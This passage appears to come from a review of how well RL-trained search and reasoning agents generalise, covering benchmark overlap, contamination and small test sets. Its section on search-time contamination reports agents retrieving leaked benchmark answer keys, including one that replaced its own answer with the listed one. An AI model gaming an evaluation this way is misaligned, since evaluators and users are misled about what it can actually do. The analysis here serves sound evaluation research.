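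A comparison with Search-o1 avoids the disputed figure and is also fairer than one with RAG. On this comparison the 7B agent gained 14.5 points on the generated test and 13.3 on BioASQ, and the 3B agent gained 10.8 and 6.1. Sampling error on a BioASQ gain is about 3.3 points either way. So the larger agent kept nearly all of its gain on the experts' questions, and the smaller one kept a little over half. (The 3B agent's lead over PaperQA2 on BioASQ, 2.4 points, is within the error.)

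I would not read much into the contrast between the two sizes, because training was unstable and the reward collapsed to zero in some runs.

The averages also don't show that the trained 7B agent did worse than RAG on questions about genetic mutations, which make up 3.6% of the data. The agent scored 26 and RAG scored 45.

### How independent the two biomedical tests are

The generated test shares source abstracts with the training set. If the random split was over individual questions, a test question from an abstract that yielded three questions had a 99% chance of having at least one of the other two in training. For example, one question might ask which gene is mutated in retinoblastoma, and another which childhood tumour RB1 mutations cause. An agent that has learned to answer the second would find the first easier. The effect is probably modest, because training leaves the retrieved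 abstracts out of the update and rewards only the answer to the question asked. Each question includes the PubMed number of its source, so anyone could split the data by abstract instead, train again and measure the difference.

BioASQ largely avoids this problem. The training questions come from roughly 20,000 of 16 million abstracts, so a randomly chosen abstract has about a 1 in 800 chance of being one of those used. But BioASQ influenced the training data in another way. The researchers had two language models propose question categories based on 300 BioASQ questions, then merged these with categories of their own. They put the final categories, with example questions, into the prompt that produced the training set.

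This was a sensible way to get questions that biomedical researchers might ask, but it means the training questions resemble BioASQ's in topic and form by design. The gain might have been smaller on an expert-written set that played no part in the design. The categories don't reveal answers, so any advantage comes from familiarity with the kind of question.

Like the Wikipedia datasets, the two tests share their documents, retriever, prompt and scoring rule, and GPT-4.1 added synonyms to both answer keys. Habits that suit any of these shared features will help an agent on both tests. The 7B model also answers about a quarter of the questions in each test without searching, probably because it was trained on many of the abstracts before reinforcement learning.

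Both tests also suit a simple routine. As training went on, the agents increasingly extracted keywords from the question, searched for them and answered straight away. *PaperSearchQA* attributes this to a lack of variety in the training questions, each of which needs one abstract and has one short answer. The same routine works on BioASQ's factoid questions, so a good score on them is little evidence that an agent can combine several papers or weigh conflicting findings.

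On the generated test, the trained agent scored 57.2 on questions in their original wording and 44.9 on reworded ones. The default retriever, BM25, ranks abstracts by the words they share with the query, so the agent can find an abstract more easily when the question repeats its terms. The 12.3-point gap is about twice the 7B agent's 6.2-point drop from the generated test to BioASQ, and its score on reworded questions is almost the same as its BioASQ score. The drop on BioASQ may therefore come mostly from wording. But rewording may also have lowered the score by making some questions vaguer. These figures cover only the trained agent, so they show that rewording affects its score but not whether it affects the gain.

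### Simulated statistics and published analyses

In *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026), the test set differs more from the training set. The trained agent receives a scientific question and a dataset, writes code in the statistical language R, and reports a p-value and a conclusion. It must choose the statistical test itself, and it does not search documents.

The 8,642 training tasks use simulated data. For each of 27 statistical methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a script that creates suitable data and runs the appropriate method on it to produce the answer key. The researchers varied the subject, sample size, effect size and wording. The test, P-Bench, has 425 tasks based on economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics teaching materials. Its answer keys come from rerunning the original analyses, and experts checked every task.

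Scoring converts each p-value to a z-score:

$$z(p)=\Phi^{-1}(1-p/2)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The strict score requires the right conclusion and a z-score within 0.5 of the key's. In one training task, the agent must decide whether response times differ between two groups of servers. The times are heavily skewed, so the key uses a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and gives p = 0.0184 (z = 2.36). Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives p = 0.0712 (z = 1.80). An agent that used Welch's test would reach the wrong conclusion at the usual 0.05 threshold and miss the key's z-score by 0.55.

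Miao and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 3,851 successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then trained it with DAPO, a variant of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward. The table shows the 7B model's single-attempt scores in percent. P-Bench's hard tasks need careful model specification or contain deliberately added data faults.

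| Training | Easy, right conclusion | Easy, strict | Hard, right conclusion | Hard, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| Imitation only | 51.6 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.6 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 25.2 |
| Both | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |

Simulated training improved performance on real data. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, although it worked much better after imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the strict score by 35.5 points on easy tasks and 16.3 on hard ones.

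In an analysis of one attempt per task, operational failures, apparently attempts that never reached a usable result, fell from 185 of 425 to 36 after training. Strict successes rose from 124 to 212. Among the attempts that did not fail this way, the success rate rose only from 52% (124 of 240) to 54% (212 of 389). This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained agent, because the tasks that only it completed were probably harder. The trained agent also chose the wrong method less often, in 7% of completed attempts, down from 21% before training. Still, much of the gain on P-Bench seems to come from learning to work reliably in an R environment that is the same in training and testing.

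Training and P-Bench also share statistical methods, including Mann–Whitney tests, t-tests, mixed-effects models, Cox regression and instrumental-variable regression. The paper describes the 27 training methods only by family, so it is unclear whether any of P-Bench's 17 method categories is missing from training. The results therefore support the claim that the agent can recognise when a practised method fits unfamiliar data, but not that it can use a method it never practised.

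The training tasks and P-Bench overlap less in their data faults. Only 60 training variants contain added faults, either missing values or outliers. P-Bench includes outliers, unequal variances and clustered observations, where several measurements come from the same person or group. Some ordinary training tasks also have clustered data, with a method suited to it in the answer key. Strict accuracy rose from 12.1% to 23.1% on P-Bench tasks with added faults, and from 33.8% to 57.2% on clean tasks. The percentages imply about 91 faulty tasks, of which the agent solved 21 instead of 11. With so few tasks, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 22 percentage points. Training covered faulty data less than any other part of P-Bench, and the evidence of transfer is also weakest there.

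The scoring favours the trained agent in one respect, because nine tenths of its reward depended on how close its p-value was to the answer key's on the same z-scale that the strict score uses. On easy tasks, GPT-5.4, which had no such training, reached the right conclusion more often than the 14B version of Fisher-R1 (92.9% to 87.4%), yet their strict scores were nearly equal (64.7% and 64.2%). On hard tasks, Fisher-R1 led on both measures, but its strict lead of 2.5 points is well within sampling error for 222 tasks.

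Miao and colleagues argue that the gains reflect generalisation because P-Bench prompts are less similar to training prompts than training prompts are to one another. This makes near-copies unlikely. But the training prompts come from templates and are bound to be very similar to one another, so even fairly similar test prompts could pass this check. The check also compares only the text of the prompts, and a question about server speeds can look entirely different from one about tumours but still need the same test for the same reason.

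### LitQA2 and the problem of small tests

Experts sometimes write so few questions that sampling error hides all but the largest effects. In *Aviary*, Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions that each require finding a specific passage in the biology literature. One question is which of several gene-editing tools most efficiently produces a particular mutation in human T-cells.

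Unlike the other two studies, this one took its training and test questions from the same human-written set. Of the 248 questions, 49 formed the test set and 199 were available for development. (The reported split of the 199 is 149 for training and 40 for validation, which leaves ten unaccounted for. An 80–20 split would give 159 and 40, so 149 may be a misprint.) The test questions were therefore in-distribution, but the documents changed, with a search index of 18,955 papers for training and a separate one of 5,519 for the test. On BioASQ, by contrast, agents search the collection they trained on.

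The Llama model first imitated 430 successful attempts by a larger model. It then went through expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a model repeatedly attempts questions and trains on its own successes. Its test score rose from 30% to 72%, mostly during the imitation stage.

The test has 49 questions, so each is worth about two percentage points, and the 95% interval around 72% runs from about 59% to 85%. The 42-point gain has an interval from about 24 to 60, so the model clearly improved. But the test is too small to distinguish 72% from the previous best of 67%, or to confirm the small extra gain from expert iteration. The highest reported score, 89%, came from a majority vote over a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent's answers. Repeated attempts reduce the randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

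Narayanan and colleagues released the 49 test questions with the paper, so later models may have seen them, but LitQA2 is still in use. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives LitQA2 results with 95% confidence intervals and supplies a search tool that contains all the questions' source papers.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced LitQA3, a successor to LitQA2 with 168 questions. Most are new, and the rest are reworded from LitQA2. All require a written answer, so agents can't guess from a list. At a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, compared with 14 for a set of 49 questions. An 8-point margin is small enough to detect large gains, but too wide to detect the differences of a few points that often separate competing methods.

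### What real papers add to a generated test

| | BioASQ | P-Bench | LitQA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Generated from abstracts | Simulated | From the same human-written set |
| Test tasks | Expert-written questions | Published analyses and teaching materials | Human-written questions |
| Test size | 1,609 | 425 | 49 |
| What changes | Author of the questions | Data, subjects and wording | Questions and search index |
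| What stays the same | Abstracts, retriever, synonym method, scoring | R environment, answer format, z-scale, several methods | Question format, tools, scoring |

BioASQ and P-Bench come from a different process than the training tasks, so an agent can no longer score well just by learning how GPT-4.1 phrases a question or how neatly a simulation behaves. But the researchers still choose the environment and the scoring, and usually keep both as they were in training.

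Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SciLENS*, tested one agent on two generated test sets and four published ones. They generated the agent's training questions from networks of papers that cite one another. The generated tests had 500 questions each and shared no networks, starting papers or questions with the training data. Reinforcement learning added 3.2 and 9.8 points on the generated tests, an average of 6.5, and 1.2, 3.1, 3.7 and 7.5 points on the published ones, an average of 3.9. A larger gain on the generated tests would be expected if such tests overstate generalisation, but with so few tests and such varied gains, the difference could be chance.

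Gains over the untrained model were far larger but are weaker evidence of scientific reasoning. On PubMedQA, a published set of yes/no/maybe questions, the untrained model scored 15.0, well below the score expected from guessing. Imitation raised this to 73.8 and reinforcement learning to 77.5. Zheng and colleagues explain that the untrained model often failed to read the tools' responses or to chain searches together. Most of the improvement on PubMedQA therefore probably came from learning to operate the tools, which were the same in every test. All six tests were also graded by the same language model, from which the agent had been trained. Using questions from real papers does not show whether the agent would do as well with other tools or another grader.

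## Test questions that repeat the training data or turn up in search results

A test measures generalisation only if its questions are new to the agent. Keeping the exact test questions out of training does not guarantee that they are new. The training set may contain the same question in different words, or the agent may come across a web page that lists the question with its answer.

### Repeated questions within one dataset

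Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the test and training questions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (a smaller set of search-engine questions). Each dataset's standard split is random and leaves no exact duplicates, but rewordings of the same question can appear in both the training and test sets.

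They measured two kinds of overlap. A test question has answer overlap if one of its accepted answers, after standard text normalisation, is also an accepted answer to a training question. A program can check this, but the measure is loose, because two unrelated questions whose answer is David Bowie would count. TriviaQA accepts an average of 13.7 answers per question, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, so a match is more likely in TriviaQA.

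Question overlap is stricter because it requires a training question with the same meaning and the same answer. For each of 1,000 random test questions per dataset, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers. They matched "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", for example, with the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". In 81 of 100 sampled matches, the two questions differed by only one or two words.

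| Share of test questions with | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question overlap | 33.6% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer overlap | 71.7% | 63.6% | 57.9% |

Lewis and colleagues then split the scores of existing systems by type of overlap. The table gives their exact-match scores (in percent) on Natural Questions. Fusion-in-Decoder retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages and writes an answer from all of them. T5-11B and BART answer closed-book, meaning without retrieving any text. The last system finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

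| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the nearest answer | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Repeated questions make up a third of the test but account for about 45% of Fusion-in-Decoder's correct answers. BART does no better overall than the copying program and almost never produces an answer it did not see in training. Retrieval helps with new questions, but even the best system gets only about a third of them right.

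Memorisation probably does not explain the whole fall from 71.3 to 34.5. Questions that several people typed into Google tend to be about well-known subjects, which are easier to look up. Lewis and colleagues also expect common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer in the last group. A system that had never trained on Natural Questions would probably do worse on that group too, and the drop in its scores would show how much of the fall comes from difficulty.

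### Overlap between different datasets

These rates do not apply to an agent trained on one dataset and tested on another. The 33.6% rate for TriviaQA measures overlap with TriviaQA's own training questions, which Jin and colleagues did not use. The 32.5% rate for Natural Questions is relevant because they both trained and tested their agents on that dataset. If repetition helps their agents at all, it mainly raises the in-distribution score, which makes transfer to the other datasets look worse than it is.

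Some repetition across datasets is still likely, because Google users and quiz writers ask about many of the same facts and MuSiQue builds some of its questions from Natural Questions. Having seen one component of a question before helps only to a limited extent, however. Trivedi and colleagues point out that an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes k independent steps with probability p^k. With p = 0.7, it answers a three-hop question correctly 34% of the time, or 49% if it has memorised the answer to one of the three steps.

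Training on a dataset that MuSiQue was not built from avoids one link between training and test questions. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on all 90,447 HotpotQA questions and tests on HotpotQA, 2Wiki, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. HotpotQA is not one of MuSiQue's five sources, but 2Wiki's comparison templates come from HotpotQA's training questions, so the training data is still linked to the 2Wiki test.

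No count like that of Lewis and colleagues seems to exist for the usual search-agent pairings, such as Natural Questions and PopQA. The closest is from document retrieval. In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) compared the 250 topics of Robust04, a test of news search, with about 10.4 million queries used to train retrieval models. They searched for queries with similar meanings, checked the closest matches by hand, and found near-duplicates for 172 topics (69%).

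Most of that overlap came from the large number of queries. Before the manual check, 181 topics had a likely match in the full collection, but only 53 (21%) had one in its smaller part, MS MARCO, which has 367,013 queries. The training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA are smaller still, with about 170,000 questions together. Robust04 topics, such as "lyme disease", are also broader than quiz questions, which ask for one particular fact. So probably fewer than 21% of TriviaQA or PopQA questions have a near-duplicate in the agents' training data, though this is a guess from a different kind of test.

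Fröbe and colleagues also trained models with and without the duplicated queries and compared their scores on nDCG@10, which rates the ordering of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.461 without the duplicates and 0.457 with them. Another fell from 0.394 to 0.373, and a third rose from 0.194 to 0.214, which moved it from last place to fourth of five. So duplicates in the training data do not reliably raise scores, but they can change the ranking of models.

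Searching for shared strings of words is a poor way to rule out overlap, because it can miss passages that give the same facts in other words. *BRIEF-Pro* (2025), which trains a model to shorten retrieved documents, reports low overlap in five-word sequences between its training and test passages (0.095 for MuSiQue and 0.029 for 2Wiki) and concludes that contamination is negligible.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for problems equivalent to those in two programming benchmarks. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces. The most effective standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

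Researchers can also choose test questions by how close they are in meaning to the training examples. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) kept only questions so unlike the training examples that the model was very unlikely to have memorised the answers. Adding two training datasets that teach simple numerical reasoning improved scores on the subset of these questions where the researchers expected a benefit. Some transfer therefore occurs even without overlap, at least for that kind of reasoning.

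### Training on the test questions themselves

Repeated questions inflate a score only if the agent learns something from them that it would not learn from other questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested the extreme case by training models directly on the test set. They call such a model an oracle and define the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) as

$$\mathrm{OPG}=\frac{P(M_{\text{test}})-P(M_{\text{train}})}{P(M_{\text{test}})}$$

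Here P is single-attempt accuracy on the test set, M_test is the oracle, which is trained on the test questions, and M_train is the same starting model trained on the normal training set. If M_test scores 80% and M_train scores 60%, the gap is 25%.

They calculated the gap for reinforcement learning (with GRPO) and for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as percentages. MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler contain mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains Spanish medical exam questions. The models did not use search.

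| | MATH | GSM8K | DeepScaler | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.80 | 88.40 | 35.70 | 52.24 |
| Reinforcement learning, training set | 74.04 | 91.72 | 42.36 | 75.20 |
| Reinforcement learning, test set | 74.00 | 91.87 | 42.64 | 75.60 |
| OPG, reinforcement learning | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Supervised, training set | 42.00 | 75.36 | 23.51 | 35.52 |
| Supervised, test set | 64.20 | 79.04 | 36.76 | 52.24 |
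| OPG, supervised | 34.58 | 4.66 | 36.04 | 32.01 |

Under reinforcement learning, practising on the test questions brought almost no advantage. The gap stayed below 2% when the researchers changed the algorithm, the model family, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the sampling settings. They conclude that the benchmarks are redundant and that testing on unseen questions no longer shows whether a model generalises. (They support this with separate tests on semantically distant and counterfactual problems.)

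A near-zero gap has other possible explanations, including successful generalisation. If a model learns a method that works on every problem of a certain kind, its score on those problems doesn't depend on which of them it practised on.

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning memorises little. The MATH oracle trained on the test questions for up to five passes and still got 26% of them wrong. Each update in supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the written answer, whereas reinforcement learning uses the answer key only to set the reward, so a model that never produces the right answer gets no information about what that answer is. If so, the oracle did not memorise much of the test, and comparing other models with it is a poor way to detect memorisation.

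Training on a tenth of the MATH training set also produced most of the gain, with a score of 73.64 against 74.04 for the whole set. If the other questions add so little, replacing them with test questions can hardly matter. On HeadQA, training on a tenth of the training set raised the 7B model's score from 52.24 to 72.94. The untrained 3B model had scored 54.96, more than the untrained 7B model, so something other than medical knowledge probably limited the 7B model's score. Training may have mostly corrected how the model gave its answers.

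The large supervised gaps are not a sound guide to an ordinary generalisation gap either, because they compare two models that training had mostly made worse. The model trained on worked solutions from the training set scored below the starting model on all four benchmarks. The supervised oracle scored below the starting model on MATH and GSM8K, and the same as it on HeadQA.

Supervised fine-tuning can also leave only a small gap between accuracy on seen and unseen questions. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, using worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half it had seen and to 87.3% on the other half. On TrueDetective, a related benchmark, accuracy stayed flat (28.3% and 27.7%). The model generalised almost perfectly to new MuSR questions but apparently not beyond MuSR, although TrueDetective is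 weak evidence because the model scored close to chance on it throughout.

The OPG therefore shows that an ordinary split cannot separate a model that memorised its training questions from one that learned to solve that kind of question. It doesn't show that the model learned nothing, or that the test is useless for comparing methods. In the same experiments, the test detected a difference between a 7B model trained on half of GSM8K's training set, which scored 91.14, and one trained on a tenth, which scored 88.76.

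The formula also makes gaps look small because it divides by the oracle's whole score, most of which the model could already achieve before training. On GSM8K, the 3B model rose from 83.02 to 87.04 with normal training and to 87.98 as an oracle. The OPG is only 1.07%, but normal training achieved 4.02 points of the oracle's 4.96-point gain, so it missed 19% of the available gain. Dividing by the oracle's gain would be more informative for measuring what training added.

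HotpotQA is the only dataset in these experiments that belongs to the search-agent suite. On it, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.85 after normal training and 78.05 as an oracle (an OPG of 0.26%), and Llama-3-8B scored 78.22 and 78.45 (0.29%). Chen, Zhang and colleagues give no score for either model before training, and the gap would also have been close to zero if training had changed nothing. The scores are far above the 43.3 of Jin and colleagues' search agent, probably because the models received the relevant passages or were scored more leniently.

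Repeated questions probably affect search agents' scores less than one would expect from the 2020 rates. If practising on the actual test questions adds a fraction of a point, practising on rewordings of a third of them should not add much. Jin and colleagues' 7B base agent beat RAG by 6.6 points more on Natural Questions than on PopQA. For repetition alone to explain this difference, the agent's gain over RAG would have to be about 20 points larger on the repeated questions than on the rest (6.6 divided by 0.325). That seems unlikely, although longer training or a larger model might lead to more memorisation. Anyone with the agent's answers could check this using Lewis and colleagues' published labels, which mark the repeated test questions.

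### Answers found during search

An agent with access to the live web can find a list of test questions with their answers, because researchers publish their benchmarks online and other people copy them. An agent that searches only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia is very unlikely to find such a list. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that worked out its own answer, found a copy of the benchmark, and replaced its answer with the listed one.

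Researchers counted how often three agents from the search company Perplexity, while being tested on a benchmark, retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, with short factual questions; and GPQA, with difficult science questions. The agents retrieved a copy on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0–1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9–4.2% of GPQA attempts. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved such pages, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

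When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the overall HLE score would fall by only about half a point, because so few questions were affected. Han and colleagues argue that small effects matter when leading models have similar scores, citing two OpenAI models that differed by 2.2 points on HLE. Half a point is too little to reverse the order of those two models, though it could do so for models with closer scores.

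Blocking Hugging Face gives better evidence than comparing affected questions with unaffected ones, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. On GPQA, the agents scored no higher on affected questions than on the others, but one agent's accuracy on the affected questions fell when it lost access to the site.

The count is a lower limit because it covers only pages on one site with the benchmark's name in their URL. When Han and colleagues restricted the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Copies and discussions of the questions posted after release may explain the difference, but the restriction also removes legitimate newer pages.

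Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers anywhere on the web. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, on six medical benchmarks and had a language model check whether each retrieved page contained both the exact question and its answer. The table lists how often this happened and the agent's accuracy with search off and on.

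| Benchmark | Questions | Leaked answer found | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

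Finding a leaked answer has a strong effect on the agent's accuracy. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 19% of cases when it reached a page containing a leaked answer and in 79% one turn later, although counting turns without an answer as wrong exaggerates the jump. But leaks cannot explain most of the accuracy gained from search. On MedXpertQA, search raised accuracy by 12 points, while leaked answers appeared on fewer than 1% of questions.

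Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, on the HLE questions. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's 24.8% score overall and its 20.8% score on questions where the search returned no benchmark-related address. The two scores come from different sets of questions, both small. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so those answers can add at most two points to its score.

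MedMCQA is the more serious case. The agent got about 95% of the questions with leaked answers right and 85% of the others. Leakage added about 2.5 points to its total score if it would otherwise have got 85% of the leaked questions right, and about 5.5 points if it would have got only 72.5%, its overall accuracy without search. This range is only a rough estimate because Wang and colleagues did not rerun the benchmark with the leaking pages blocked.

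Finding the answer online raises a model's score little if the model already knows it. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The leakage rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much leaked pages inflate a score, and researchers also need to measure the score without those pages.

Whether a retrieved page counts as a leak also depends on what the benchmark tests. Valyu, an agent that searches curated sources, found no leaked answers on MedQA. On PubMedQA, Wang and colleagues report leaks on 65 of 100 questions in one part of their paper and 78% in another, which they attribute to the agent's access to PubMed, whose abstracts are the source of the questions. If a benchmark tests reasoning, finding the source abstract may reveal too much. In a test of literature search such as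 BioASQ, finding the right abstract is the task, and only a page with the answer key would be a leak.

Leakage can distort the measured gain from training as well as the final score. Reinforcement learning may teach an agent to search more often and open more pages, which gives it more chances to find a copy of the test. Suppose the starting model finds leaked answers to 2% of the questions and the trained agent finds them for 10%, and half of these leaks turn a wrong answer into a right one. Leakage then adds 1 percentage point to the score before training and 5 after it, so 4 points of the measured gain come from finding leaked answers.

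## Answers the model already knows

An agent can answer a question without finding a leaked answer if its model learned the answer in training. For example, it may be able to name Britney Spears's birthplace without sending a query. If it searches, finds a page with the same answer and responds correctly, its score goes up even though the search didn't contribute to the answer.

The model could have learned the answer to the test question about Britney Spears from ordinary articles about her, or from a page that lists the question with its answer. Only the second case is contamination. Developers can try to filter test questions out of the training data, but they cannot filter out general knowledge and keep the model useful, so a benchmark free of contamination can still measure memory.

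### What reward adds without search

Jin and colleagues trained one comparison model on the same questions as their search agent, with the same kind of reward but no search engine. The table shows exact-match scores (in percent) for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column repeats the search agent's gain over RAG, so the two gain columns show what training added without and with documents.

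| Test set | Direct answering, untrained | Trained without search | Gain without search | Search agent's gain over RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.4 | 29.7 | +16.3 | +13.1 |
| TriviaQA | 40.8 | 53.9 | +13.1 | +5.3 |
| PopQA | 14.0 | 20.2 | +6.2 | +6.5 |
| HotpotQA | 18.3 | 24.2 | +5.9 | +13.4 |
| 2Wiki | 25.0 | 27.3 | +2.3 | +14.7 |
| MuSiQue | 3.1 | 8.3 | +5.2 | +13.8 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 29.6 | +17.6 | +22.4 |

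On the three mostly single-hop sets at the top, training without search added about as much as training with search, or more. It added 13.1 points on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, so a paper could report that gain as out-of-distribution generalisation even though it had nothing to do with searching. The search agent's 5.3-point lead over RAG on TriviaQA could come entirely from whatever produced that gain.

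HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue show the opposite pattern, with gains at least twice as large when the agent could search. The gains without search cannot simply be subtracted from the gains with search, because recalling a fact adds nothing when a retrieved passage already contains it. Still, better recall does not explain the search agent's gains on these three sets well, which strengthens the case that it learned something about multi-hop searching.

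On one test, Bamboogle, the smaller 3B base model scored lower after training with search (8.8) than after training without it (22.4).

Some of the gain without search probably comes from the form of the answers and not from recall. Asking the untrained 7B model to reason step by step lowered its score on Natural Questions from 13.4 to 4.8. The prompt can hardly have removed facts from the model, so more of the answers were probably in a form that exact match rejects. On Bamboogle the same prompt raised the score from 12.0 to 23.2, which suggests that much of the 17.6-point gain there comes from reasoning before answering, which the direct-answering baseline did not do.

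As in the comparison with RAG, the untrained model is an instruct model and the trained one started from a base model. The difference matters little here, because the instruct model gained 13.6 points on Natural Questions and 12.9 on TriviaQA after the same training.

### How reward brings out stored facts

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, studied recall separately from search and reasoning. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer single-hop questions with no documents and no written reasoning. A larger language model judged each answer, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the models could not score by memorising the training answers.

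Accuracy rose by an average of about 10 percentage points across Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 21.4% to 34.1% on Natural Questions and from 49.4% to 59.9% on TriviaQA. Accuracy also rose when Yang and colleagues trained on one of these datasets and tested on another. Supervised training on the correct answers raised the Qwen model's Natural Questions accuracy to only 23.7%.

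To see where the gains came from, they drew 128 answers to each test question from each untrained model and counted the correct ones. They then looked at the questions where the untrained model's single most likely answer was wrong. After training, the models correctly answered about 52% of these questions when 9 to 16 of the 128 answers had been correct, and still answered 6–13% when none had been.

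A model may contain a fact even if none of its 128 sampled answers is correct. If it produces the correct answer 1% of the time, the chance of missing it in all 128 samples is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Over many training attempts, a rare correct answer can still appear, and the reward then reinforces it. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples were also the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain.

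Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes stored answers easier to produce and adds few new facts. With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32, and by 256 attempts the gap had mostly closed. On SimpleQA, where the untrained models answered only about 4–5% of questions correctly, training brought no meaningful improvement. It is less clear why rewarding one fact helps a model recall another it never practised.

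The grader may account for part of the measured gain. In a check of 200 outputs, its only errors were rejections of answers that people accepted, which made up 11% of outputs before training and 5% after. If the sample is representative, about 6 points of the gain come from answers becoming easier for the grader to recognise. With roughly 100 outputs from each stage, that figure could be anywhere from zero to about 13.

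These results also help to interpret the 16.3-point gain of Jin and colleagues' model on Natural Questions. Their untrained instruct model scored 13.4 under exact match and 21.4 with the more lenient judge. The two tests used different prompts and selections of questions, but the comparison suggests that up to 8 of the 16 points could come from putting known answers into an acceptable form. When Yang and colleagues switched to an exact-match reward like Jin and colleagues', Qwen's accuracy rose by 3.7 points instead of 12.7. Better recall and better formatting, neither of which requires better search, both appear to contribute.

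### Telling contamination from knowledge

A correct answer given without documents does not show how the model learned it. A more specific test is to give the model the beginning of a benchmark question and check whether it can write the rest word for word. Having seen the question helps with this in a way that knowing mathematics or geography does not.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this test on mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5 models, the family that Jin and colleagues used. They gave each model the first 60% of each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the model reproduced the remaining text exactly.

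| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models completed none of the problems in the last two benchmarks, which appeared after Qwen2.5. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained many of the older problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem's text.

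The result does not show that Qwen2.5 has seen the test questions of TriviaQA or HotpotQA. The completion test would also be harder to apply to those questions, because a ten-word question leaves only a few words to complete and a model might guess them. The test would work better on longer questions, such as those in MuSiQue.

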